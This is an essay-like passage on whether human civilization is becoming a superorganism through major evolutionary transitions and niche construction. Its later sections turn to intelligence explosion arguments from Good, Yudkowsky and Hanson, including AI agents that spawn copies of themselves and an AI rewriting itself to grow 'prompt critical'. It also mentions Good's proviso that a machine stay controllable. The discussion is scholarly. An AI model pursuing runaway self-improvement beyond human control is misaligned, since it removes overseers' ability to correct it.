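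But any state that grew richer and better organised would probably do most of this. It could afford more officials and import grain after a drought, whether or not it was turning into an organism. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, also doubts that complexity has to bring control. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, ran complex societies with far less control from above. Nejad Kourki adds that the prediction could be self-fulfilling, because people who think a loss of freedom is inevitable have little reason to resist it.

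### Farming and the economic superorganism

The economist Lisi Krall dates the turning point to the beginning of grain farming, thousands of years before the first cities. In her account, hunter-gatherers could each fend for themselves, and the need to keep moving held their numbers down, so only 6 to 10 million people were alive when farming began. Grain keeps well and next year's harvest is uncertain, so farmers grow as much as they can. The surplus feeds people who do other work, the population rises, and the larger population needs more grain. Before long nobody can survive outside the common enterprise. Krall (2023) calls the result a superorganism in *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution*, and regards global capitalism as a later version of it.

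Krall's best evidence comes from the many species of ants and termites that grow fungus for food. She finds the same pattern in their colonies, which expand and divide their labour more and more finely. Ants have nothing like human culture, so she concludes that farming itself produces the pattern and that culture only helped people to start farming. She uses "superorganism" only for the way a farming species organises its material life, and does not claim that humans became one in the biological sense, as some ants did.

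The timing in Carmel's data is awkward for Krall's argument. He finds no sign of more specialised work in the settlements of the Levant and eastern Anatolia until about 6,000 years ago, at least 4,000 years after farming began. If the loop from grain to surplus to specialists was as powerful as Krall thinks, it took a very long time to show. Perhaps it also needed something else, such as the central government that Carmel suggests may have encouraged specialisation in the first cities.

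Other proposed dates are much further apart. Carmel mentions a rival theory by Andersson and colleagues that puts the transition at the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, puts it in the future and thinks the new individual might be a partnership between people and machines. The dates differ mainly because the researchers are looking for different things. Carmel and colleagues, who edited the journal issue where most of these proposals appeared, call the field "still largely speculative".

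### A shift from genes to culture

Carmel admits that his hypothesis lacks a detailed mechanism. Waring and Wood (2021) propose one in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*. People inherit genes from their parents, but they also inherit language, skills, rules and technology from one another, and Waring and Wood think this cultural inheritance is taking over from genetic inheritance. Since much of culture belongs to groups rather than to individuals, they expect the group to become the main unit of selection. Waring said in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* that human evolution "seems to be changing gears". He and Wood set out the argument more fully in a preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, and published the theory in *BioScience* in 2025.

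Their case for the speed of culture uses the breeder's equation, with which animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change:

ΔZ = h²S/G

Here ΔZ is the trait's change per unit of time, h² is the share of its variation that is inherited, S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, and G is the length of a generation. If h² is 0.5, S is 2 units and a human generation is 25 years, the trait changes by 0.04 units a year. If people instead learn the trait from others and pass it on within a year, it changes by 1 unit a year, 25 times as fast. Learners can also choose whom to copy, which may raise S.

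The equation gives the speed of a change but doesn't show whether the change is beneficial, and harmful habits such as smoking have also spread quickly. Culture hasn't always changed quickly, either. Waring and Wood point out that stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because early humans lacked the genetic capacity to learn more from one another.

Waring and Wood divide the shift into three stages. At first, genes limit how much culture people can acquire. Then genes and culture reinforce each other, as when dairy farming spread together with the ability of adults to digest milk. In the last stage, cultural change solves problems before genetic change can. For example, a caesarean section saves a mother and baby who might otherwise have died in childbirth. A daughter born this way is more likely to need a caesarean herself, so later generations depend more heavily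 on hospitals. Waring and Wood judge that humanity has recently entered this stage but is far from completing the transition, because genes still strongly shape human traits.

The spread of farming is also evidence that groups can win at the expense of their members. The health and nutrition of early farmers got worse, yet well-armed farming states spread over most of the world. If selection had acted only on individuals, farming should have been less attractive to people who had the choice. The example isn't conclusive, because many people may not have had a choice once their populations had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering.

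Waring and Wood define two indices to track the transition. The first is culture's share of the differences between people that culture and genes together explain. The second is the share of the variation in fitness (roughly, the number of surviving children) that comes from differences between groups. If the total variance in the number of surviving children is 4, and differences between groups account for 1 of that, the second index is 0.25. Both indices should approach 1 as the transition nears its end.

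Both indices measure differences, so they can give odd results. If every child attended an equally good school, schooling would explain none of the remaining differences in literacy, and the cultural share would fall even though schools mattered as much as ever. The problem is worse for the group index, which would be zero if all of humanity became one group, because there would be no differences between groups. Waring and Wood's theory is therefore about rival groups, and they predict firmer boundaries between groups and greater differences among them. That could describe nations becoming more like organisms, but it gives no reason to expect a single global organism.

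### Leaky groups

Rival groups must also be separate enough to compete. The biologist Stephen Stearns doubts that human groups still are, and titled a 2007 paper *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*. In Waring and Wood's summary, he argues that migration makes groups genetically more alike and trade makes them dependent on each other, so selection between them weakens. McShea quotes his suggestion that the transition stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy".

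Waring and Wood reply that cultural groups can stay distinct while their genes mix. They cite the Kuba kingdom in Africa, where founding a state increased genetic mixing among formerly separate peoples. This is a fair answer about migration, but it doesn't address trade. A country that depends on its rival's microchips loses something when the rival fails, even if their cultures are distinct.

McShea defines an entity as a set of parts that are well connected to one another and less well connected to anything outside. He compares human groups to a box of chocolates that have begun to melt, so that it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. He belongs to a family, a university department and a tennis club, each with different members, and trade associations cross the borders of states. A liver cell, by contrast, belongs to only one liver, and the liver to one body. McShea concedes that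 he is relying on impressions, and suggests that researchers map people's interactions and calculate how separate each group is. This might show that a nation is less of an entity than it looks and a family more of one.

### Societies rarely have offspring

Even a group with firm boundaries would need a way to reproduce. McShea separates three modes of selection. In the reproductive mode, organisms with useful traits leave more offspring, and each offspring is a new variant exposed to selection. In the growth mode, the winner spreads, as one aspen clone may take over a hillside. In the persistence mode, the winner outlasts the others, like a microbe that survives in a protective cyst. All three occur in nature, but McShea attributes complex adaptations only to the reproductive mode, because it exposes so many variants to selection at once.

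Most human societies leave no daughter societies, although some split and European states founded colonies around the world. Societies that succeed usually do so by growing. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Nejad Kourki quotes, remarks that large trees are not fitter "for having more cells". Nejad Kourki considers this pattern among societies the decisive reason why the biological theory does not apply to them. The theory explains how bodies and biological colonies became so well organised by treating them as members of a reproducing population, and societies do not form such a population.

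Sterelny also finds few suitable competitors among the hunter-gatherers of the deep past. People moved between bands so often that the bands hardly differed in ways selection could act on. Language groups did differ from one another, but they did not act as units. Each community also met only a few others, and selection works best on large populations. Nejad Kourki accepts that these arguments are weaker for settled villages, which were larger and more tightly bounded.

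A defender could say that societies don't need offspring, because they copy each other. Japan's constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's, without one society conquering or replacing another. But this spread Prussia's constitution rather than Prussia itself. Davison and Michod accordingly treat groups of traditions, such as all the skills needed for hunting large game, as the new individuals. Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like an organism. If so, copying can explain why good institutions become common without making any society an individual.

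The lack of reproductive specialization points the same way. Carmel found that human societies reverse the order seen in the biological cases. In bodies and insect colonies, reproduction is the first task the parts divide, in groups of hundreds, and other specialists appear much later. Human societies have other specialists at a few thousand people, but still have no breeding caste at more than a billion. Carl Simpson, whose work McShea describes, explains why reproduction comes first in animals. A colony that starts from a random sample of its parent's members will include some defective ones, while a few dedicated reproducers can avoid passing defects on. Corals, which lack dedicated reproducers, have almost no division of labour, while bryozoans, tiny colonial sea animals, have both.

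Carmel's answer comes from the biologist Eva Jablonka. A colony that evolves through its genes can change only if some of its members leave more descendants than others, but a society can change when its living members change their behaviour, so it needs no sterile workers. This explains how societies can become complex without a breeding caste, but not how they would suppress internal conflict. A breeding caste helps suppress conflict because sterile workers have no children of their own to favour over the colony, whereas human officials can have children to favour over their society.

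McShea adds that human specialization is reversible, since a fireman can become a pianist, while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. In established transitions, the parts also lose features they no longer need. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost many of their genes, and animal cells have fewer internal structures than free-living cells. Human brains have probably shrunk over the last few thousand years, which might be a similar loss, but McShea considers the evidence inconclusive.

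McShea also thinks that people are still physically able to survive alone in the wild. This is compatible with Carmel's near-complete inseparability, which is about city-dwellers lacking the knowledge to start again. People can regain lost knowledge within a generation if someone teaches them, but a mitochondrion can't regain its missing genes. So far, people could reverse their dependence, even if many would die in the attempt.

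### A population of one

Overlapping memberships stop being a problem if the candidate individual is civilization as a whole, because a person's family, employer and tennis club are all inside it. By McShea's definition, global society might even be a better entity than a nation, since there are no people outside it. But the biological theory requires competition as well as firm boundaries, and global civilization has no competitors. Nations do compete, but their borders are leaky.

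Critics of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, once raised a similar objection, that the biosphere has neither rivals nor offspring. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle had been one of those critics, but in 2014 he argued that selection can work through survival alone. If half of 2,000 living planets have a 50% chance of surviving each era and the other half have a 90% chance, then after ten eras only about one of the fragile planets is left, along with about 350 of the sturdy ones. Nearly every survivor then has whatever made it sturdy, even though no planet ever reproduced.

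That still takes many planets, but in 2018 Tim Lenton and colleagues described how these trials could happen one after another on a single planet. When living things destabilise their surroundings, extinctions follow and the survivors form a new arrangement. This repeats until an arrangement lasts. The longer it lasts, the more chances it has to acquire other features that help it survive.

A civilization could in principle go through the same process by collapsing and rebuilding until it found institutions that endured. Individual polities have collapsed many times. But the Americas and Eurasia have belonged to one system for only about five centuries, and that system has never collapsed and rebuilt, so its survival so far is the result of a single trial. McShea accepts that a single enduring entity can gather useful changes by chance, but expects any progress towards complex adaptations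 to be "very slow indeed".

Selection through survival also favours whatever lasts, whether or not it improves. A civilization that avoided risky inventions might well outlive one that kept making them. Even if the Gaia argument works for civilization, it is a reason to expect stability, not a takeoff.

Human society may be able to improve without selection acting on it as a whole. Its many firms, laboratories and governments compete with one another and copy what works. Sterelny thinks that prehistoric groups adapted too quickly for selection between groups to explain much of their adaptation. He gives more weight to people learning from each other and from surroundings that earlier generations had changed.

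## How people change themselves by changing their surroundings

When earlier generations alter their surroundings, those surroundings can change the species through its genes as well as through what its young learn. Beavers are the standard example. They dam a stream, and the resulting pond changes which plants and animals live there and how nutrients move through the water. Beaver families repair the dam, so the pond can outlast the animals that made it. Natural selection then favours the beavers born there that are best at living in a pond.

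Biologists call this niche construction, and they call the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next an ecological inheritance. The idea goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who objected in the early 1980s to the view that organisms fit themselves to a fixed environment. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he thought they make their own conditions out of "bits and pieces" of the world. The term is broad, and *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) applies it even to the layer of warm, moist air around a mammal's body. Most such changes have no evolutionary consequences, so a biologist who thinks one did has to show that it altered selection and that some population evolved in response.

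### A model with two genes

The biologists Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, turned these steps into a mathematical model in 1996. It has two genes. One of them has a "builder" version, whose carriers add to some resource, as beavers add to the supply of deep water. The amount of the resource, R, runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on how common the builder version has been. If p is its frequency, and each of the last n generations counts equally, then

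R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The other gene has versions A and a, which don't affect the resource but whose effects on fitness depend on it. Two copies of A add to an animal's fitness in proportion to R, two copies of a add to it in proportion to 1 − R, and one copy of each adds an amount in between. If nothing else affects this gene, A spreads when R is above one half, and a spreads when R is below it.

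Suppose that n is 20 and the builder version goes from absent to universal in a single generation. R then rises by only 0.05 per generation, so selection does not favour A during the first ten generations. Now suppose that R has reached 1 and the builders vanish in a single generation. Selection continues to favour A for nine more generations. Laland and colleagues call the initial delay inertia and the continued evolution after the cause has gone momentum. The simplest textbook models have neither, because they keep the fitness of each variant constant.

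Niche construction can also spread a trait that harms its carriers. If builders' offspring inherit A more often than other animals' offspring do, the builder version can spread along with A, even when building does the builders more harm than good. *An introduction to niche construction theory* lists abrupt shifts and repeating cycles as other possible outcomes. *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 1999) uses a later version of the model, in which the resource can renew itself or run down on its own.

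The longer a generation's changes to its surroundings last, the more they matter to later generations. One equation in *Niche construction in quantitative traits* multiplies a generation's contribution by a factor μ for every generation that has passed since. If μ is 0.9 and each generation builds the same amount, the contributions add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, so each generation eventually lives with ten times what it could build for itself. If μ is 0.5, it lives with only twice as much. The equations can't show how often such build-ups happen in nature, so we also need actual cases.

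### Milk

Babies make lactase, the enzyme that digests the milk sugar lactose, and most people stop making it after weaning. About a third of the world's adults keep making it, a trait called lactase persistence. It is common where people have a long history of dairy farming, as in northern Europe, and rare in much of East Asia.

| Date | Evidence from Europe |
|---|---|
| about 7000 BC | farmers were using milk, which left fats in their pots |
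| 4700–4600 BC | oldest known DNA with the European variant for persistence |
| about 1200 BC | roughly one in eight of the dead on a battlefield in northern Germany had the variant |
| today | about nine in ten people in the same region have it |

The two earliest dates come from a 2022 study by the chemist Richard Evershed and his colleagues, who used ancient DNA and about 7,000 fat residues from pottery. As Scott-Phillips and colleagues note, research has shown that dairying came before the variant spread, so people changed their diet and the new diet then changed their genes. Before that research, many biologists had long thought that the variant spread first and made dairy farming worthwhile.

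The lactase persistence variant became common only around 1000 BC, some six thousand years after Europeans began using milk. Simpler explanations than the model's inertia could account for this delay. A mutation has to arise before selection can favour it, and a rare variant spreads slowly at first whatever the cause. Herders could also turn milk into cheese or yoghurt, which removes much of the lactose. Mongolian herders have lived largely on dairy foods for about 5,000 years, yet few of them are lactase persistent.

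Evershed's team found that the amount of milk people used in a given place and period did not predict the rise of the variant any better than an assumption of constant selection. They suggested that famine and disease drove much of the selection, because lactose can give adults without the variant diarrhoea, which may kill them if they are starving but is otherwise usually a nuisance. Dairying was still necessary, since the variant is useless to an adult who never drinks milk. But if they are right, the strength of the selection came partly from events that had little to do with dairying.

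### Whether niche construction is a separate process

In *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003), the leading advocates of niche construction, call it "a second major participant in evolution", after natural selection. Manning and Godfray (2004) quoted this in *Niche Markets*, their review of the book, and added, "Bold claims indeed." Ten years later, Laland and four sceptics debated the question in a joint paper by Scott-Phillips and colleagues, using lactase persistence as their test case.

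The sceptics recognise natural selection, mutation, migration and random drift as the four evolutionary processes. Each directly alters how common genes are in a population. Dairy farming did so only indirectly, by changing which variants natural selection favoured, just as a colder climate might have. The sceptics think Laland has mistaken a cause of natural selection for a fifth evolutionary process. They also complain that the definition of niche construction covers everything an organism does, although its advocates call the subject neglected.

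Laland replies that a colder climate is a poor comparison, because the weather does not depend on what a population of herders does. Dairying and the gene affected each other for many generations, and people kept herds on purpose, using learned knowledge. He would extend the word "process" to anything that consistently steers selection in one direction. He also thinks the idea has led biologists to questions they would otherwise have missed, such as how a beaver's pond affects its distant descendants.

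The sceptics have the stronger argument about processes. Laland concedes that standard theory can handle any of these cases, and no one in the debate produced a finding that it could not explain. The remaining disagreement is about words and about which questions biologists are likely to ask. It does not affect the premise that civilization changes itself by changing its surroundings, because both sides accept that herding feeds back on human genes.

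### Canals, cities and the rules that go with them

The same loop can run without any change in genes. A long canal takes many families to dig, and those upstream can leave the others dry. The villages along it need rules for sharing water, someone to enforce them, and a way to get people to clear the silt each year. Their children grow up learning how to maintain the canal and whom to obey about it. A village with bad rules loses harvests until it copies its neighbours or breaks up. On Bali, associations of rice farmers have shared water in this way for about a thousand years, and they set their planting dates through a network of water temples.

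Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, set out a theory of sociocultural niche construction in a 2015 paper, *Ecology in an anthropogenic biosphere*. Human groups transform land by working together, dividing up tasks and trading with people who aren't their relatives, and they learn these practices from one another. Each generation therefore inherits altered land and a way of working it, as well as genes. Ellis argues that selection acts on all three together. Societies that reshape the land more intensively can feed more people, and the larger population then needs the land to stay that way.

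Cities add further loops. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how writing and bureaucracy may have developed together, and how the spread of writing created a need for schools. Cars made it practical to live in scattered suburbs, where people then needed cars. Jansson's examples are brief and mostly come from other scholars, so they show that such loops are plausible but not how strong they are.

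For the effects to build up, each generation has to keep what the last one learned. *The origins of human cumulative culture* compares this to a ratchet, which turns only one way. Chimpanzees have traditions too, but researchers have not found them building tools with more than three parts. In humans, learning that builds up this way usually produces something nobody could recreate from scratch.

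The ratchet sometimes works because people copy others instead of thinking for themselves. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause serious illness over the years. A clever cook who skipped a step would save hours, notice nothing wrong, and slowly poison the family. The method survives because most cooks follow it without knowing why it works.

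### Three hundred times faster

Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, has tried to measure how much faster culture lets people adapt than genes alone would. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he starts with maps of where nearly 6,000 species of land mammals live, grouped into genera, families and orders. He compares the area each group covers with its age, number of species and spread of body sizes. He uses these three as rough measures of how much the group has evolved.

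From those relationships he calculated that a typical group of mammals would need 88 million years and some 2,200 separate species to cover as much land as humans do, which ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026) puts at about 51 million square miles. *Homo sapiens* did it as one species in about 300,000 years, or roughly 300 times faster. The grey wolf has the next-largest range of any mammal, about half that of humans, according to Cottier's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* (2026). All living people together are less genetically varied than some single populations of chimpanzees, so genetic change can hardly account for the difference.

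Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human groups that share a language and customs, and found that the human territories are generally smaller. People live almost everywhere, but each group specialises in its own surroundings, and a hunter from the Kalahari might not survive long in Greenland.

The figure of 300 depends heavily on the starting date, which Perreault sets at the appearance of the species. The University of Cambridge reports that people began to use new kinds of African habitat, including equatorial forest and desert, only about 70,000 years ago. Counting from then would raise the ratio to more than 1,200, while counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, would lower it to 44. Both ratios are large, but they differ by a factor of nearly thirty.

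The comparison with mammals also has weaknesses. Perreault used maps of where mammals live today, which can be a poor guide to how far a group once spread. *The present does not reflect the past* compares modern and fossil ranges for 127 families of land mammals and finds that they differ by more than 1,000 kilometres in 65 of them. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* (2025) supports his assumption that older species tend to have larger ranges, but the strength of the link varies with the level of classification.

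Comparing 300,000 years of human history with tens of millions of years of mammal evolution could also exaggerate the gap, because change looks faster when measured over shorter periods. Perreault's own earlier paper, *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), found this effect in both human technology and animals' bodies. A burst of change stands out over a century but averages out over a million years. When he corrected for this, culture still came out faster than biology, so the direction of the result is probably right even if the number is unreliable.

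The cause is also uncertain. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Cottier that the advantage might instead come from cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of them. These would be hard to separate from culture, since people pass culture on partly by talking and working together.

A high average speed is also not enough for a takeoff, which requires the speed to rise because of earlier improvements. The University of Cambridge describes the widening of the human niche after 70,000 years ago as self-reinforcing, and suggests that wider social networks helped people exchange ideas and enter new habitats. But *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* offers another explanation for the faster cultural change that began about 50,000 years ago. The climate then swung unusually often between warm and cold, which would have favoured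 animals that could change their habits quickly. Neanderthals show signs of a similar speed-up at about the same time, which is easier to explain by something both species lived through than by a self-reinforcing process within one of them.

### Energy and computation

Perreault's maps show only where people live. In *Scaling the human niche*, the anthropologist Marcus Hamilton measures how much they do there by the energy they use. The bodies of people in industrial countries burn about as much energy as those of hunter-gatherers, and about as much as one would expect of any mammal their size. But people in industrial countries use more energy outside their bodies, for things such as heating, transport and industry. Energy use outside the body averaged about 3,600 watts per person across countries in 2014, ranging from 200 in South Sudan to 9,500 in the United States and 26,000 in Qatar.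 Qatar's figure is about 325 times what a body uses at rest.

Hamilton treats computation as a dimension of the human niche, alongside energy, thinking and social life. He argues that people's capacity to process information has grown over the long run together with their energy use and the size of their networks. These measures describe how large the niche has become, not how good people have become at changing it. Qatar uses a great deal of energy to cool buildings and liquefy gas for export, but this doesn't make its people 130 times better at improving their surroundings than the South Sudanese.

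Hamilton also explains why direct evidence of human niche construction is so scarce. The process takes several generations, which is too long for most anthropologists to observe in the field and too short to resolve at most archaeological sites. He therefore compares many societies at one time instead of following one society through time. This can reveal which features occur together but not which came first, and the lactase case shows how easily researchers can get the order wrong.

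### Modification and improvement

A society modifies itself when its own work changes its surroundings in ways that then alter the genes, skills or institutions that govern what it does next. People who built canals, for example, changed the land, which then changed their rules about water and what their children had to learn. Learning to sew fur clothing after moving into the Arctic does not count, because people were adapting to a cold they had not caused. Lactase persistence does count, even though herders did not intend it.

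The change can be deliberate and quite small. Jansson gives the example of Sweden, where people drove on the left until 1967. Most of their cars came from countries that drove on the right, so the steering wheel was on the left and drivers could not see well enough to overtake safely. The Swedes eventually changed their traffic rules to fit the cars.

Laland and the sceptics also disagree about whether such changes tend to be improvements. Laland expects niche construction to help its makers on average in the short run, since animals that wrecked their surroundings at random would soon die out. But he accepts that effects can build up, so a change that is useful now may do harm generations later. The sceptics doubt even the short-run tendency, and point to parasites that compete for a host's resources and kill it sooner than they otherwise would. They think nothing weeds out harmful changes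 to the environment the way natural selection weeds out harmful genes.

Irrigation shows how long the harm can take to appear. River water contains a little salt, which stays in the soil when the water evaporates. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams argued that this had slowly ruined the fields of southern Mesopotamia. Farmers grew about as much wheat as barley around 3500 BC, but wheat tolerates salt less well, and by 2100 BC it made up only about 2% of the crop. Grain yields fell by nearly two-thirds between 2400 and 1700 BC. Other scholars have disputed the yield figures and how much of the decline salt caused. If Jacobsen and Adams were even partly right, the canals fed the first cities for many centuries while damaging the land, and anyone who judged them after the first few hundred years would have called them a clear improvement.

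Changes can also leave a society more fragile. Carmel and colleagues cite a model by Ben-Oren and others in which specialists increase the number of skills a population has but make it less resilient if its numbers crash. For example, if a village's only smith dies, nobody left there knows how to work metal.

Some changes that work well make later ones harder. People build habits and equipment around a standard until replacing it is more trouble than putting up with it, as with railways whose gauges do not match at a border. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because its navigators expected metric units and the manufacturer had used American ones. Jansson also mentions Minitel, a network that gave French households online services years before most people had heard of the internet, but may later have slowed the internet's spread in France.

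## Whether civilization improves its own ability to improve

### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines could cause an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* also quotes his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

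Good's argument that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow has a gap. By definition, the first machine can design a better one than people can, but that doesn't mean later gains will be as large. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: if a designer's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of what it can design rises by the same amount. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110. If every later machine also adds 10%, the tenth successor scores about 259. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before, which Good's wording also allows, the scores go 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and never reach 120.

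As Tyler argues, the designer doesn't have to be a machine, so a civilization would also qualify if it could produce better designers.

### Products, methods and discoverers

A civilization can improve the products it makes, the methods people use to discover things, or the discoverers themselves. A plough is a product. Writing, printing, universities and computers improve the methods, because people can use them on problems their inventors never thought about. Improving the discoverers would mean changing human brains or building machines that do research.

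Suppose the people of a town know 1,000 useful things and discover ten more each year, so their knowledge grows by 1% a year. If one of this year's discoveries is a better plough, they will still discover about ten things next year. Then someone sets up a printing press, and people waste less time rediscovering what their neighbours know. They now make 20 discoveries a year, which is 2% growth. But after fifty years they know 2,000 things, and 20 more is only 1% again. In this example, one better method speeds up growth, but the effect slowly wears off. To keep the rate up, the town needs a continuing supply of better methods, or more or better discoverers. A plough can increase the number of discoverers by feeding a larger population, as in Kremer's loop.

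Good's intelligence explosion requires better discoverers, because each machine in his series is a better designer than the last. A takeoff here means a lasting rise in the rate of improvement. A civilization could take off with the same human brains if each new method helped people find the next one soon enough, or if its population kept growing.

People improve products all the time and methods of discovery at long, irregular intervals, but they have hardly improved the discoverers themselves. Iodised salt prevents a deficiency that can stunt a child's mental development, and schools teach skills that nobody is born with, but both help people use the kind of brain humans already had. Machines can do more to extend their own abilities. Evans and colleagues describe AI agents that can start copies of themselves, give each copy a subtask and combine the results. An agent that did this in AI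 research would be working to improve discoverers like itself.

### Whether a fixed brain matters

Tyler, who credits design to networks of people and machines, does not think it matters much that the human brain stays the same. When he started programming, he wrote machine code by hand and spent much of his time fitting programs into 32 kilobytes of memory. Later, software took over the memory management, translated high-level languages into machine code, reorganised old programs and found errors. He expects machines to take over the rest one task at a time, while people review the results less and less often. He predicts no sudden speed-up when the last person leaves the process, because machines will already be writing most of the code by then. When the engineer Eric Drexler asked for proof that an intelligent self-improving system could exist, Tyler cited human civilization as an example.

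Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same history. Farming, science and computers all produced large gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms, so modern scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. He sees the same pattern in natural selection, which shaped countless genes, very few of which changed how selection itself works. The genes for sexual reproduction are an exception, since they let selection try new combinations. An AI could use its gains to improve its own speed, size and design. Yudkowsky therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history, and thinks people who extend the historical curve into the future are using the wrong evidence.

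He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, to explain why a past curve can mislead. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Fermi's pile reached an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them the average would have been 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and stopped in time. Someone who knew only the pile's earlier output, and kept adding uranium to see what happened, would have had no warning of the faster growth.

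Civilization's growth is slowed by long delays, such as the time it takes to train scientists and build factories. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can improve itself without waiting for such things, for example by rewriting its own software. The term comes from nuclear physics, but he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy from uranium to minds. If he is right, civilization's slow growth is weak evidence of how fast such an AI could grow, so it can't be used to show that the AI would grow quickly either.

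Yudkowsky draws his evidence from human evolution. The evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* was not followed by a step to *Homo sapiens* that took ten times as long, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but defends a longer one with much the same conclusion. However, the comparison only covers how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains by trial and error over thousands of generations. Finding improvements may be much easier or much harder for an engineer.

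Evans and colleagues credit the earlier advances to new forms of social organisation. They note that intelligence among primates rose with the size of the social group rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. They also found that AI models that reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, did better on hard problems by simulating an argument between different points of view, and that thinking for longer was not enough. After prompting the models to hold more of these internal debates, they concluded that the debates were a cause of the models' accuracy. Such debates became more common when developers rewarded base models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

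The next intelligence explosion, in their view, will come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and will look more like the growth of a city than the rise of one enormous mind. The study of reasoning models supports the idea that argument improves thinking, but it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky because the argument takes place inside a machine whose makers can redesign it. They could make every participant faster or add a thousand more, which no parliament or university can do with its members.

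Tyler's loop exists whether or not brains are fixed, but a fixed brain could limit how fast the loop runs. If each discovery needs some thinking that only people can do, better tools speed up everything except that step. For example, if people spend one month of a ten-month project thinking, even infinitely fast machines could make the project only ten times as fast. If machines can do the thinking too, that limit disappears, and Yudkowsky's objection no longer applies to Tyler's combined system of people and machines. Falling returns to research could mean that human thinking already limits progress, although harder problems would also cause them.

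### Local and shared gains

The economist Robin Hanson gives a different reason to doubt a runaway in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects an argument that began on a blog in 2008. He starts with tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these improvements form a loop, as when better steel goes into better lathes, the lathes cut parts for better engines, and the engines drive the steelworks. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, all the tools improve quickly together. Hanson says these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and he counts no more than three in history that had a lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

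Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which plans to keep such a circle to itself. It would sell almost nothing, use each improved tool to improve the others, and start competing only when it could undercut most industries in the world. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people make better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because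 a tool needs thousands of small insights to become useful, and these usually build up in a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky instead explains the failure mainly by recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A mouse helps a programmer a little with some tasks but doesn't change the programmer's brain, so little of the gain feeds into the next round of improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea. Both explanations predict that Engelbart's team would fail, so its failure isn't evidence for one over the other. They predict different results for a small group that could modify its own discoverers. Yudkowsky expects the gains to compound inside the group, while Hanson still expects the group to need everyone else's small insights.

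Engelbart's case is much less of a problem for the claim about civilization, because almost everyone who worked with computers eventually used his team's ideas, even though the team itself gained little from them. Hanson lists conditions that keep one competitor from pulling far ahead of the rest, such as information leaks, shared technical standards and dependence on suppliers. The same conditions help civilization as a whole, because they let people everywhere use an improvement, wherever it began.

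Hanson thinks no single part of the economy will leave the others behind, but according to Yudkowsky, he has predicted that an economy run by machine intelligence could double in size in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky also attributes to him, roughly and without his confirmation, the view that discoveries have so far yielded only a little more than people put into them, which would explain why the world economy has grown exponentially for decades. A jump from doubling every few decades to doubling every year would be a takeoff if it lasted and earlier improvements had caused it, but steady exponential growth is not.

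### Bottlenecks outside the system

However good its own design becomes, a system may need things that it can't provide for itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, builds this objection from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If I is a system's intelligence, O the effort that goes into improving it and R its resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, then

dI/dt = O/R

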